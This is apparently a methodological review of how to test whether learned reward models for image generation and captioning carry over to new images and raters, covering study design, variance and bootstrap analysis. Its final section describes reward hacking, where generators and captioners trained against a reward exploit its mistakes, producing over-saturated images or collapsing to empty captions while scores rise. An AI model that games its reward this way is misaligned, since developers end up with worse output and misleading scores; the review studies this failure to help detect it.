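| ImageReward | 67.5 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| MPS without the mask | 74.1 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 58.8 |
| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

The mask specifies which quality MPS should score. Without it, MPS gives one score for all of them. Adding the mask raised accuracy on detail by 26 points but accuracy on overall choices by only 0.1. Judging the qualities separately therefore barely improved predictions of this panel's overall preferences. It could matter much more for a new panel with other priorities, such as people who print large posters and care about detail.

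Zhang and colleagues conclude that not all preferences are strongly correlated and that improving one quality may worsen another. The table supports the first claim but doesn't test the second. It shows that a score can predict overall choices fairly well but predict judgments of detail only about as well as guessing.

Safety is a more extreme case. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models on MJ-Bench. On the safety pairs, excluding ties, PickScore was right 42.2% of the time and a later version of HPS v2 41.3%, both worse than guessing. The paper's own model has a small, separately trained add-on for each quality, and its larger version scored 93.6%. A reward learned from overall choices may therefore give safety no weight, or even favour unsafe images.

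### How qualities combine into a choice

In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a reward that is a weighted sum. They trained a multimodal model on human answers to 61 yes-or-no questions about an image's composition, quality, fidelity, safety and fit to the prompt. To score a new image, the model answers the questions, and each yes adds that question's weight to the reward. The researchers used logistic regression to fit the weights to 44,000 human choices from HPD v2 and ImageReward's dataset.

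VisionReward scored 81.7% on HPD v2's test set, and HPS v2 scored 83.3%. So a weighted sum of simple answers predicts overall choices nearly as well as a reward model that doesn't show how it reaches its score. Accuracy rose with the number of questions, but removing those with the smallest weights lowered it only slightly. On a test of 500 new pairs, VisionReward scored 59.5% and PickScore 57.6%, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score.

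A developer could adapt this kind of reward to a new panel of raters by refitting only the 61 weights. It seems that raters' priorities could often affect which video they prefer. Among pairs of generated videos that the researchers selected for a clear gap in total reward, the higher-scoring video was worse on at least one broad quality in about 28% of pairs. These comparisons use VisionReward's own scores, so some of the conflicts may be its mistakes.

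*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* studied how people and multimodal models combine qualities when they judge images. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style, the presence of the requested objects and overall quality. Their choices on overall quality correlated most strongly with their choices on aesthetics, and strongly with those on every other quality except the presence of the requested objects. The paper suggests that people may care relatively little about whether those objects are present.

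A weak correlation between a quality's ratings and people's choices doesn't necessarily mean that people care little about that quality. If both images in most pairs contain the requested objects, the presence of those objects can't explain many choices, even if nobody would accept an image without them. A better test would use only pairs in which one image lacks a requested object.

The models' overall choices correlated moderately with people's (0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but the relationships among their ratings differed from those among people's ratings. Claude's overall choices depended strongly on whether the objects were present, and GPT-4o's ratings of the separate qualities were almost unrelated to one another. Noise may explain some of this, since GPT-4o's ratings of each quality correlated with people's at only 0.34 to 0.50. Still, a model that agrees with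 people overall for different reasons may stop agreeing when the images change.

Separate ratings from a model help only if the model can judge each quality. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* tested whether models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could recognise impossible body positions in computer-generated figures. GPT-4o was right 51.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for a human evaluator. The models often mistook natural but energetic poses, such as kicking a football, for impossible ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

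HPDv3++, the dataset from *HPSv3++*, has about 95,000 image pairs labelled for how well they follow the text and 117,000 labelled for aesthetics. Because the labels are separate, a developer can see that the reward model is more accurate on fit to the text (88.1%) than on aesthetics (79.1%). Both figures may be too high, since AI judges filtered out about a third of the original human labels.

The dataset doesn't record which image people preferred overall, so it can't show how they combine the two qualities. In a later comparison of trained generators, the same researchers asked people to pick the image that fitted the prompt better and had better visual quality. When one image fitted better and the other had better visual quality, raters had to decide for themselves how much each quality mattered, and their answers don't record the weights they used.

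### Problems with separate ratings, and what to do about them

A rater who loves an image may overrate its accuracy as well as its beauty. This is the halo effect, in which one strong impression influences every answer, and it makes unrelated qualities look related. Suppose accuracy, beauty and a rater's general liking are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the liking is added to both scores. The scores then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The correlations among the AI researchers' ratings could be partly due to the halo effect, because the same person answered all seven questions about a pair.

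Having different people rate each quality removes the part of the halo effect that comes from a rater's personal liking for an image. It doesn't remove the part that arises when a beautiful image makes nearly everyone overrate its accuracy. To measure this shared effect, researchers can alter an image's colours or lighting without changing its content, then show each version to a different group. If the accuracy scores differ by more than chance would explain, a halo effect is the likely cause. Asking raters to identify specific faults first may also help. Liang and colleagues had raters mark the implausible parts of the image and the prompt words it misrepresented before giving any scores.

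Qualities can also be correlated without any halo effect, because a better generator tends to improve several at once. This correlation makes the weights hard to estimate. If one image in a pair always beat the other by the same amount in accuracy as in beauty, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would predict exactly the same choices as weights of 0.3 and 0.7. In ordinary linear regression with two qualities, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5.3 when ρ is 0.9. Researchers would then need roughly five times as many comparisons for the same precision. They would need fewer if they chose pairs in which the qualities conflict, such as a plain image that fits the prompt and a beautiful one that doesn't. If two questions almost always get the same answer, merging them is simpler.

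Asking more questions also raises the chance of a false positive, as comparing more pairs of generators does. At the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30% with seven independent qualities and about 96% with 61. One remedy is to choose a single main question before collecting the data and treat the rest as exploratory.

If all seven questions matter, Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. With p-values of 0.004, 0.008 and 0.03 and four larger ones, the first two count as real differences and the third doesn't, since 0.03 is above 0.05/5. (OffPG's gains on the captioning study's three questions were large enough to survive such a correction.)

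Finally, different panels may use the same word for different things. A distorted hand lowers a different score in each of these datasets:

| Dataset | Quality that covers a distorted hand |
|---|---|
| RichHF-18K (Liang and colleagues) | Plausibility |
| MHP (Zhang and colleagues) | Detail |
| HPDv3++ | Aesthetics |
| The seven-quality study | Anatomy |

A reward trained on HPDv3++'s aesthetic labels could therefore disagree with MHP's raters about aesthetics even if both groups had the same taste. Results also depend on the design of the test. PickScore had almost no correlation with plausibility in RichHF-18K, but it picked the right image in 89.6% of MJ-Bench's artifact pairs when ties were excluded.

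The remedy is to give both panels the same written definitions and examples. Xu and colleagues gave VisionReward's raters more than ten examples for each judgment, and the raters' answers were consistent 89% of the time. That figure is inflated by chance agreement, because many questions had one answer that was much more common than the others. Researchers can check whether the definitions worked by having both panels rate some of the same images and calculating cross-kappa for each quality.

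Shared instructions can also remove real differences between panels if they specify which quality takes priority when two conflict, as HPD v2's did. To measure a new panel's priorities, researchers should define each quality precisely but let raters decide how much it matters to their overall choice.

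## How would one build a test that separates new images from new raters?

The captioning study changed the photographs and the raters together, so its results can't show how much each change mattered. To separate the two, researchers can ask old and new raters to judge both old and new images, then score the same reward on all four combinations. (Here "old" means that the images or raters supplied training data.)

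### The four combinations

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, with one pair of images for each, and 60 raters from the same platform. A full test takes five steps:

1. Before anyone votes, choose 1,000 pairs and 30 raters at random and keep them out of training. If two prompts or images are nearly identical, keep them on the same side of the split.
2. Ask the other 30 raters for three votes on each of the other 9,000 pairs, and train the reward on these 27,000 votes.
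3. Choose 1,000 of the training pairs at random and mix them with the 1,000 new pairs.
4. Ask each group of raters for three fresh votes on each of these 2,000 pairs, during the same weeks and with the same question, instructions and form.
5. Calculate the reward's accuracy separately for each combination.

Step 4 produces 12,000 votes, or 3,000 per combination. At the $0.50 per judgment that Arabzadeh and colleagues paid, it would cost $6,000.

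The old pairs need fresh votes because the reward may have overfit to the training votes. Each old pair should go to old raters who didn't vote on it in training, since people who repeat their earlier answers would make the reward look better than it is. The new raters also need some practice before the test. Each old rater has already judged 900 pairs, so without practice, part of the difference between the groups could come from inexperience.

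Here are some invented results:

| | Old raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Old images | 74% | 72% |
| New images | 70% | 67% |

Changing only the images lowers accuracy by 4 points, and changing only the raters lowers it by 2. Changing both lowers it by 7, one point more than the two separate drops combined. This extra point is an interaction, because new raters lower accuracy by 2 points on old images but by 3 on new ones. This may be because the reward can score an old pair partly from what it learned about those two images, but must score a new pair from general rules alone, some of which may reflect the old raters' habits.

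The 3-point drop matters more than the 2-point drop to a developer who plans to score new images. The bottom row of the table is enough to measure it, and Maerten and colleagues made that comparison with PAM∃LA. The top row shows whether the drop with new raters is larger when the images are also new.

The interaction is also the hardest of these numbers to measure, because it combines the errors of all four accuracies. With 3,000 votes per combination, its standard error is about 1.7 points even if every vote is independent, so an interaction of one point could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 33,000 votes per combination.

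The same design can include raters from another population. Suppose accuracy on new images is 67% for held-out raters from the original platform and 60% for a third group recruited in another country. Being new raters can't explain the third group's 7-point gap, because the held-out raters were new too.

### Comparing each accuracy with its own limit

Accuracy can also drop because the new pairs are harder or the new raters disagree more. Each combination of images and raters therefore needs its own agreement limit, the highest accuracy that any reward could reach given how much the raters disagree. The table shows how the same four accuracies could lead to different conclusions in two invented studies.

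| Images and raters | Accuracy | Limit in study A | Shortfall | Limit in study B | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old images, old raters | 74% | 80% | 6 | 82% | 8 |
| New images, old raters | 70% | 80% | 10 | 78% | 8 |
| Old images, new raters | 72% | 80% | 8 | 80% | 8 |
| Both new | 67% | 80% | 13 | 75% | 8 |

In study A, the reward gets worse. In study B, it stays 8 points below the limit throughout, so greater disagreement among raters accounts for the whole drop. Random splits should give roughly equal limits, as in study A. The limit is more likely to fall, as in study B, if the new images come from a better generator, whose outputs are harder to tell apart, or if the new raters come from a more varied population.

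Three votes per pair leave a wide range of possible values for the limit. To narrow it, the developer could choose 100 old and 100 new pairs and ask twelve more raters from each group to judge all 200, which adds 4,800 votes.

The old raters can also serve as a benchmark. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) divides raters into an evaluation group, whose labels score the models, and a benchmark group, whose labels simulate human competitors. In our test, the new raters would be the evaluation group and the old raters the benchmark group. If the majority of three old raters matched a new rater's vote on 68% of new pairs, a reward that matched 67% would predict new raters' votes almost as well as three old raters do. The paper models both groups' labels as draws from the same distribution, but we can't assume that here because we are testing whether the groups differ.

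### Why images and raters are both samples

The 67% accuracy comes from 30 people and 1,000 image pairs, but the developer wants to know the accuracy for other people and images. A different sample of either would have given a somewhat different accuracy. Statisticians call raters and images random factors when they are sampled from larger populations to which the result should apply.

The psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) that language researchers often allowed for differences between participants but not between words or sentences. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises his argument that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies, just as participants do. Suppose forty people recognise ten nouns faster than ten verbs. If the analysis allows only for differences between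 people, the result may apply to other people but only to those twenty words, because one or two unusual verbs could have produced the whole difference.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that social psychologists seldom allowed for their choice of stimuli, such as photographs of faces. They showed that ignoring the sampling of either stimuli or participants can bias the analysis substantially, which can produce many false positives. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated extreme cases in which tests that allowed for only one of the two samples gave at least ten times as many false positives as intended. With the usual 5% threshold, at least half of all tests where no effect exists would give a false positive.

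The problem is worst when the ignored sample is small and the other one is large. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-scan experiments in which stimuli differed moderately in their effects. Allowing for these differences reduced the standardised effect by an average of 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli.

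Tests of image rewards often use thousands of images but few raters, so ignoring the raters is a greater risk than ignoring the images. Having each rater judge only one image avoids this problem, because no rater's habits can affect more than one vote. Kirstain and colleagues came close to this in their PickScore test, taking each of the 500 votes from a different user.

### How many raters?

Suppose raters compare a new generator with a baseline on a scale from −1 to 1, and each rater judges the same number of images. The variance of the average score is

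image variance/number of images + rater variance/number of raters + residual variance/number of ratings

Image variance measures how much the new generator's advantage differs from one image to another. Rater variance measures how much raters differ in their average scores. Residual variance covers everything else, such as one rater's unusual reaction to one image.

With variances of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.30, and three ratings for each of 1,000 images, the calculation is as follows:

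| | Three raters | Thirty raters |
|---|---|---|
| Images: 0.10/1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Raters: 0.01/3 or 0.01/30 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 |
| Residual: 0.30/3,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Standard error (square root of the sum) | 0.059 | 0.023 |
| Standard error from resampling only images | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Rater variance is by far the smallest of the three variances, but with three raters it accounts for 94% of the uncertainty, because we divide it by only three. More images would hardly help, since three raters would leave a standard error of 0.058 even with an unlimited number of images.

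Resampling only images doesn't account for which raters were chosen, because every resample contains the same three people. If they happen to like the new generator more than most people would, the average is too high in every resample.

In the captioning study's side-by-side test, OffPG's gain in informativeness was 0.0745 on this scale, with a ± value of about 0.01. If that value came from resampling photographs alone, and if the same three professionals judged all 1,000 photographs and differed as much as the raters in our example, the true standard error would be about 0.06. We then couldn't be confident that other professionals would see any gain. If thirty people had shared the work, the gain would be more than three standard errors. The variances in our example are invented, and the real raters may have differed much less.

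With only three raters, a 95% interval must also extend about four standard errors on each side instead of the usual two, because three people provide only a rough estimate of how much raters differ.

In practice, a few raters often do most of the work. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a version of the formula for unequal shares. In effect, it replaces the number of raters with

(total ratings)²/(sum of each rater's squared number of ratings)

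If one of thirty raters supplies half of the 3,000 ratings and the others share the rest equally, the formula gives 3.9, so for estimating the average, the thirty people are worth about as much as four who share the work equally. The same formula applies to images or films. In Owen's example, a Netflix dataset with about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films, a few films received so many of the ratings that his figures imply the films are worth only about 1,800 equally popular ones.

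The number of ratings per image is a separate choice. With thirty raters, one rating for each of 3,000 images would give a standard error of 0.022, slightly lower than the 0.023 from three ratings for each of 1,000 images. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

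*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) often found extra ratings of the same item more useful than adding items. The studies probably disagree partly because their scores measure different things. An average can use a single rating per image, but a score that compares a model with the majority, or with the full spread of votes on each image, needs several. In a simulation based on 350 conversations, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) needed 40 to 100 ratings per conversation for such scores. For the four-combination test, two or three votes per pair are a reasonable compromise, because estimating the agreement limit takes at least two.

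### Planning with a pilot study

Researchers can estimate the three variances from a small pilot study in which every rater judges every image, then use the estimates to decide how many images and raters the main study needs. This approach comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s.

*How Far Are We?* (2026) sets out a closely related calculation for raters who score reports on mathematical modelling. The model treats each score as an overall mean plus an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and a residual. An analysis of variance gives a mean square for each source, from which we can work out the variances:

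image variance = (mean square for images − residual mean square)/number of raters

rater variance = (mean square for raters − residual mean square)/number of images

Suppose ten raters each judge the same 100 images, and the mean squares are 1.30 for images, 1.30 for raters and 0.30 for the residual. The image variance is then (1.30 − 0.30)/10 = 0.10, and the rater variance is (1.30 − 0.30)/100 = 0.01, as in our example. With 1,000 images and 3,000 ratings, the main study would need 50 raters to bring the standard error down to 0.02.

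But ten raters are too few to estimate the rater variance precisely. If rater effects follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for that variance runs from about 0.003 to 0.04, so the main study might need anywhere from 16 to 200 raters. A pilot with more raters and fewer images would give a better estimate.

We can use the same variances to calculate how reliable a single rating is. The intraclass correlation in *How Far Are We?* is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items, here 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01 + 0.30) = 0.24. For the average of ten raters, it rises to 0.76. Generalizability theory is therefore useful for planning, but it works best when every rater has judged every item. The simple formulas above don't apply when many judgments are missing.

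### Choosing an analysis for the main study

**Multi-reader multi-case designs** come from radiology, where a new scanner has to work for doctors and patients outside the study. In the standard design, several radiologists read the same set of scans, some from the old scanner and some from the new one. For each radiologist and scanner, researchers usually calculate the probability that a diseased case gets a higher suspicion score than a healthy one. The analysis compares the scanners while allowing for variation among radiologists and among patients.

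Developers can use this design to compare two reward models on the same raters and image pairs, measuring each model's accuracy against each rater's votes. It suits a complete or nearly complete grid of raters and pairs, and it can handle scores that are not simple averages. In medicine, a biopsy can show whether a patient had the disease, but the raters' own votes are the only standard for taste. A full grid is also expensive, since 30 raters judging 1,000 pairs must cast 30,000 votes.

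**Mixed models** suit studies in which raters judge different numbers of images, or in which researchers want to adjust for something else, such as the type of prompt. A mixed model contains fixed effects, which are the differences of interest, and random effects, which describe how raters and images vary. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out models for a range of designs and give code for fitting a simple one in common statistics packages. For the four combinations, each row of data would hold one vote and record whether the reward predicted it correctly. In the statistics language R, the model could be

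`glmer(correct ~ new_image * new_rater + (new_image | rater) + (new_rater | pair), family = binomial)`

The first part estimates the effects of new images, new raters and their interaction. The term `(new_image | rater)` lets raters differ in how predictable their votes are and in how much new images reduce accuracy for them. The term `(new_rater | pair)` lets image pairs differ in how predictable the votes on them are and in how much new raters reduce accuracy for them. Coding old as −0.5 and new as 0.5 makes each main effect an average over the old and new levels of the other factor.

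A common mistake is to include only random intercepts. These account for some raters being harder to predict overall, but not for new images reducing accuracy more for some raters than for others. Barr and colleagues warn that such models can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates when participants or items vary in their response to a change. They recommend including all the random effects that the design justifies, at least when testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. But with few raters the full model may be hard to fit. Its estimates are also in log-odds, so researchers have to convert them to percentage points.

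**The two-way bootstrap** needs no model of how the votes arose and works for almost any score. It repeats the following steps perhaps 1,000 times:

1. Draw as many raters as there are in the study, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Do the same for image pairs.
3. Keep the votes that the drawn raters cast on the drawn pairs. If a rater appears twice and a pair three times, count that rater's vote on the pair six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* explains in its 2018 description of the method.
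4. Recalculate the score.

The standard deviation of the recalculated scores estimates the standard error. For the four-combination test, researchers should draw from the old raters, new raters, old pairs and new pairs separately, then recalculate all four accuracies and the differences between them each time. If a prompt has several image pairs, they should draw whole prompts. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the approach to more than two factors.

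Owen cites a proof by Peter McCullagh that no bootstrap can estimate this kind of variance exactly. The two-way bootstrap usually gives intervals that are slightly too wide, which is safer than too narrow. In our example with thirty raters, the true standard error is 0.023, and Owen's formulas give an expected two-way estimate of about 0.028. Resampling single ratings as if they were independent would give 0.012. Owen also describes a correction that subtracts twice the single-rating variance from the two-way variance. This would bring the standard error back to about 0.023, but it can occasionally produce a negative variance.

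With three raters, the two-way bootstrap would instead give too low a figure, about 0.05 rather than 0.059. Resampling three people understates how much a larger population varies, and no analysis can make up for having so few raters.

Pandita and colleagues tested how much results change when resampling keeps each rater's answers together. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, and simulated one model that answered like the raters and another with 30% of its answers randomly changed. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they resampled whole raters and 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, which ignores each person's habits. Some of this gap may come from the two-way bootstrap's tendency to overstate variance.

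In another dataset, comments were grouped into batches of 20, and the same raters judged every comment in a batch. Allowing for this raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Researchers should therefore assign raters to each image pair separately where they can, instead of giving one small team a whole batch.

The results of all these analyses apply only to the particular reward that was trained. Training the same model on other images and raters might produce a better or worse one. To make a claim about the training method, researchers have to repeat the split and the training several times, as Ouyang and colleagues did with five groups of labelers.

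### Claiming that a reward carries over

A small study can easily miss a large drop in accuracy from old raters to new ones, so a non-significant difference isn't evidence that the accuracies are equal, though researchers sometimes conclude from it that the reward carries over. They can instead decide in advance on the largest acceptable drop and then test whether the true drop is smaller. Medical researchers use such non-inferiority tests to check that a cheaper or safer drug isn't much worse than the standard one.

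The acceptable drop should depend on what the developer would do with the result. Suppose the reward scores 70% with old raters on new images, and the measure it would replace scores 60% with any raters. A drop of 10 points would remove the reward's advantage. If the developer wants to keep at least half of that advantage, the largest acceptable drop is 5 points.

In the invented results, accuracy on new images fell by 3 points, from 70% to 67%. To judge whether the true drop could exceed 5, we need its standard error. Both groups judged the same pairs, so differences in difficulty between pairs largely cancel out, but differences between raters do not. Suppose the reward's accuracy varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 0.0025. The variance of a single correct-or-incorrect result is about 0.21. With 30 raters and 3,000 votes in each group, the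 standard error of the drop is roughly

√(2 × 0.0025/30 + 2 × 0.21/3,000) = 0.0175

or 1.75 points. The table compares this study with a larger one that finds the same drop.

| | 30 raters and 3,000 votes per group | 200 raters and 10,000 votes per group |
|---|---|---|
| Observed drop | 3 points | 3 points |
| Standard error | 1.75 points | 0.82 points |
| Significantly different from zero? | No | Yes |
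| One-sided 95% upper limit for the drop | 5.9 points | 4.3 points |
| Shown to be smaller than 5 points? | No | Yes |

The usual significance test would lead to the wrong conclusion in both cases. In the smaller study, the drop is not significant, but the true drop could well be more than 5 points. The larger study has a significant drop, but its data also show that the drop is small enough to accept.

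More votes from the same people wouldn't make the smaller study precise enough. With 30 raters per group, even unlimited votes would leave a standard error of 1.3 points and an upper limit of about 5.1. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) describes the equivalent problem with too few stimuli. When everyone sees the same few stimuli, adding participants can raise the chance of detecting an effect only up to a maximum, which may be low.

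The study shows that the reward fails to carry over only if both limits are above 5 points. If 5 points lies between them, the result is inconclusive, and the developer needs more raters or has to accept a weaker claim.

A developer may also want to claim that the reward carries over to new images, new raters and both together. If the developer will make this claim only when all three drops pass their tests, each test can use the usual 5% threshold. If the developer will instead report whichever tests pass, the tests need a correction such as Holm's method. The developer should decide before testing whether the acceptable drop refers to accuracy or to the shortfall from the agreement limit, since study B above would fail a strict test of accuracy but pass a strict test of shortfall.

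### What to record and publish

Other researchers can check these calculations only if they can see who cast each vote. A useful release would include:

- every individual vote, including ties and skips, with permanent anonymous identifiers for the rater, image, prompt and generator
- which images and raters supplied training, tuning and test data, and how the researchers handled near-duplicates
- how they recruited, screened and trained each group of raters
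- the exact question, instructions and form, and the position of each image on the screen
- the number of images, raters and votes in each of the four combinations, and how many votes each rater cast
- the accuracy and agreement limit for each combination
- the standard errors, with the method used to allow for both images and raters
- the largest acceptable drop and the reason for choosing it, in a dated plan from before the test.

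## Does the transfer survive training a model against the reward?

The transfer survives some training against the reward, but often not much. A generator trained on a learned reward may improve at first, then get worse while the reward keeps rising. A developer can't use accuracy on held-out images to predict when this will happen.

### How training finds a reward's mistakes

Training a model against the reward makes it produce more high-scoring images, including ones that the reward scores higher than people would. A scoring error that was rare in the test set can therefore become common.

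Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, and people would call 200 of them good. The reward scores those 200 as 1 and correctly scores 750 of the others as 0. But it scores the remaining 50, which have garish colours that people dislike, as 2. The reward is therefore correct for 95% of the images. Now suppose that training makes an image k times as common for each point of reward, so good images become k times as common and garish ones k² times.

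| k | Average reward | Images people call good | Images the reward gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 0.30 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 1.17 | 33% | 42% |
| 10 | 1.55 | 26% | 65% |
| 20 | 1.78 | 16% | 81% |

The average reward rises in every row, but by the last row people like fewer of the images than they did before training. A developer who watched only the reward would miss this decline.

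This way of making images more common comes from a standard training goal of maximising the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original generator. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution, which multiplies each image's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. In our example, k is exp(1/λ), so k is 2 when λ is 1.44 and rises to 10 when the penalty is weakened to 0.43.

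The ideal solution only changes how often the generator makes images it could already make, but real training can also produce new kinds of output. Han and colleagues showed this by teaching a small network to place points on a curved surface in three dimensions, then training it on pairs in which points from two raised areas were preferred to points from a dip. With a weak penalty, 92% of its points had coordinates that matched the raised areas, but none were still on the surface. With a penalty 100 times as strong, 88% stayed on the surface, but only 43% matched the raised areas. An image generator can similarly learn to produce features that raise the reward in pictures that no longer look right.

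### The measurement in text

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters is expensive because they have to judge new outputs at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) replaced the raters with a fixed "gold" reward model. They fitted a second reward model, the proxy, to the gold model's judgments, then optimised a language model against the proxy and tracked the gold reward.

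According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence, then declines. (KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones.) If d is that square root, the curve is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data used to fit it. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It disappears at exp(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times as far. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, the gain peaks at d = 2.7 and is gone by d = 7.4. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping slightly late costs little.

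The same pattern appears when developers train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured win rates with GPT-4 as the judge and found that this formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain.

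In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the same gold model supplied the training judgments and scored the results. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a change of judge. New raters with different tastes could add a separate loss.

### What happens to images and captions

Image generators trained against a reward often end up with exaggerated colours. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained a generator to maximise its HPS v2 score. The score kept rising, but at around step 160 image quality collapsed, with severe over-saturation. With UnifiedReward, a reward model for several kinds of image task, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

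They blame part of this on GRPO, a common training method that makes several images for a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Two images that score 0.281 and 0.279 end up with +1 and −1, the same as two that score 0.9 and 0.1, so a negligible difference can influence training as much as a large one. They instead compared the images in each group with one another and rewarded those that won more often, which made training more stable.

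Training on other rewards changes the images in other ways. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the generator added people that the prompts hadn't asked for, and drifted towards anime when the prompt didn't specify a realistic style. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on several rewards. Training on an object detector's score steadily raised that score, but automatic measures of human preference and aesthetics fell. Combining the detector's score with a human preference score gave smaller, steadier improvements.

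Han and colleagues' results show that the comparison can depend heavily on guidance, the setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for legible text. With guidance at 4.5, the text score rose from 0.59 to 0.70, while HPSv3's score fell from 8.68 to 6.83. With guidance at 2.0, both scores rose, the text score from 0.36 to 0.93 and HPSv3's from 5.38 to 7.18. The paper lists the 7.18 as a 17.3% drop because it compares it with the untrained generator's 8.68 at guidance 4.5. Training only on the preferred image in each pair raised both scores at both settings.

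Training against a reward can make captions worse too. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using different judges as the reward. To measure quality, they gave each caption to a language model that couldn't see the image and asked it questions about the image. The table shows average scores over 11 sets of questions.

| Source of the reward | Score | Effect on captions |
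|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.9 | |
| UnifiedReward | 38.4 | Became shorter and shorter |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself | 42.5 | Became long and only loosely related to the image |
| Answers to questions (CapRL++) | 48.3 | Became more detailed |

With UnifiedReward as the judge, the captioner eventually produced only ":description", much like the blank captions in the 2019 study. Yang and colleagues think UnifiedReward gave short captions higher scores because it had been trained on the brief texts in image-generation datasets. The 38.4 figure probably dates from before the final collapse, since the language model still answered 54.9% of one set of chart questions correctly, which it could hardly have done from ":description" alone.

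The comparison favours CapRL++, because its reward also comes from a language model answering questions about the caption. But CapRL++ also improved on a separate benchmark, from 67.4 to 75.2, again according to automatic measures. A captioner could exploit this reward too, by mentioning everything in the hope of covering the answers, so the researchers added a term that favours captions under about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

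### Adding rules to five million votes

Ban and colleagues found that more votes help but don't remove the problem. Their reward was based on about five million Arena votes. After training on that reward alone, the image generator Ideogram-4 won only 26.6% of comparisons with its original version, according to an AI judge. Another generator, FLUX.2, still produced attractive images but left out more and more of what the prompt requested. With a single score, gains in beauty can make up for missing objects.

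They therefore added two rewards based on yes-or-no questions. One measures whether the image contains what the prompt specifies, using about 18 questions per prompt. The other measures whether the image contains anything unwanted, and applies only when the prompt requires strict adherence. Together with the preference reward, these raised the win rate on FLUX.2 from 50.7% to 64.2%.

The researchers then examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults: garbled text, and photographic images where the prompt had asked for another style. They built a detector for each. If a detector flags an image, a positive preference score becomes zero and a negative score stays the same. Avoiding the fault earns no extra points. When they instead gave points for passing the detectors, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the penalty. Points for passing give the generator another score it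 can raise without making better images, perhaps by producing dull ones with no text.

The penalty did not raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without it. It did seem to change what the generator won on, with clean text accounting for 9% of its wins instead of 3%. Averaging the parameters of the versions trained with and without the penalty gave the highest win rate, 66.0%.

Human votes on Arena confirm that the combined reward works, but not that the penalty helps. FLUX.2 scored 1,133 before training, 1,190 after training without the penalty and 1,202 (±13) after the averaging. The 12-point gain from 1,190 to 1,202 could be due to chance. Ban and colleagues report no Arena score for a version trained on the preference reward alone, so the evidence that this version declined comes from AI judges.

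### What happens to the people in the images

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that optimising a reward can change who appears in an image. A generator turns random noise into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture. The researchers adjusted the noise step by step to raise a reward, without training the three generators they used. Like training, this finds the images that the reward scores highest.

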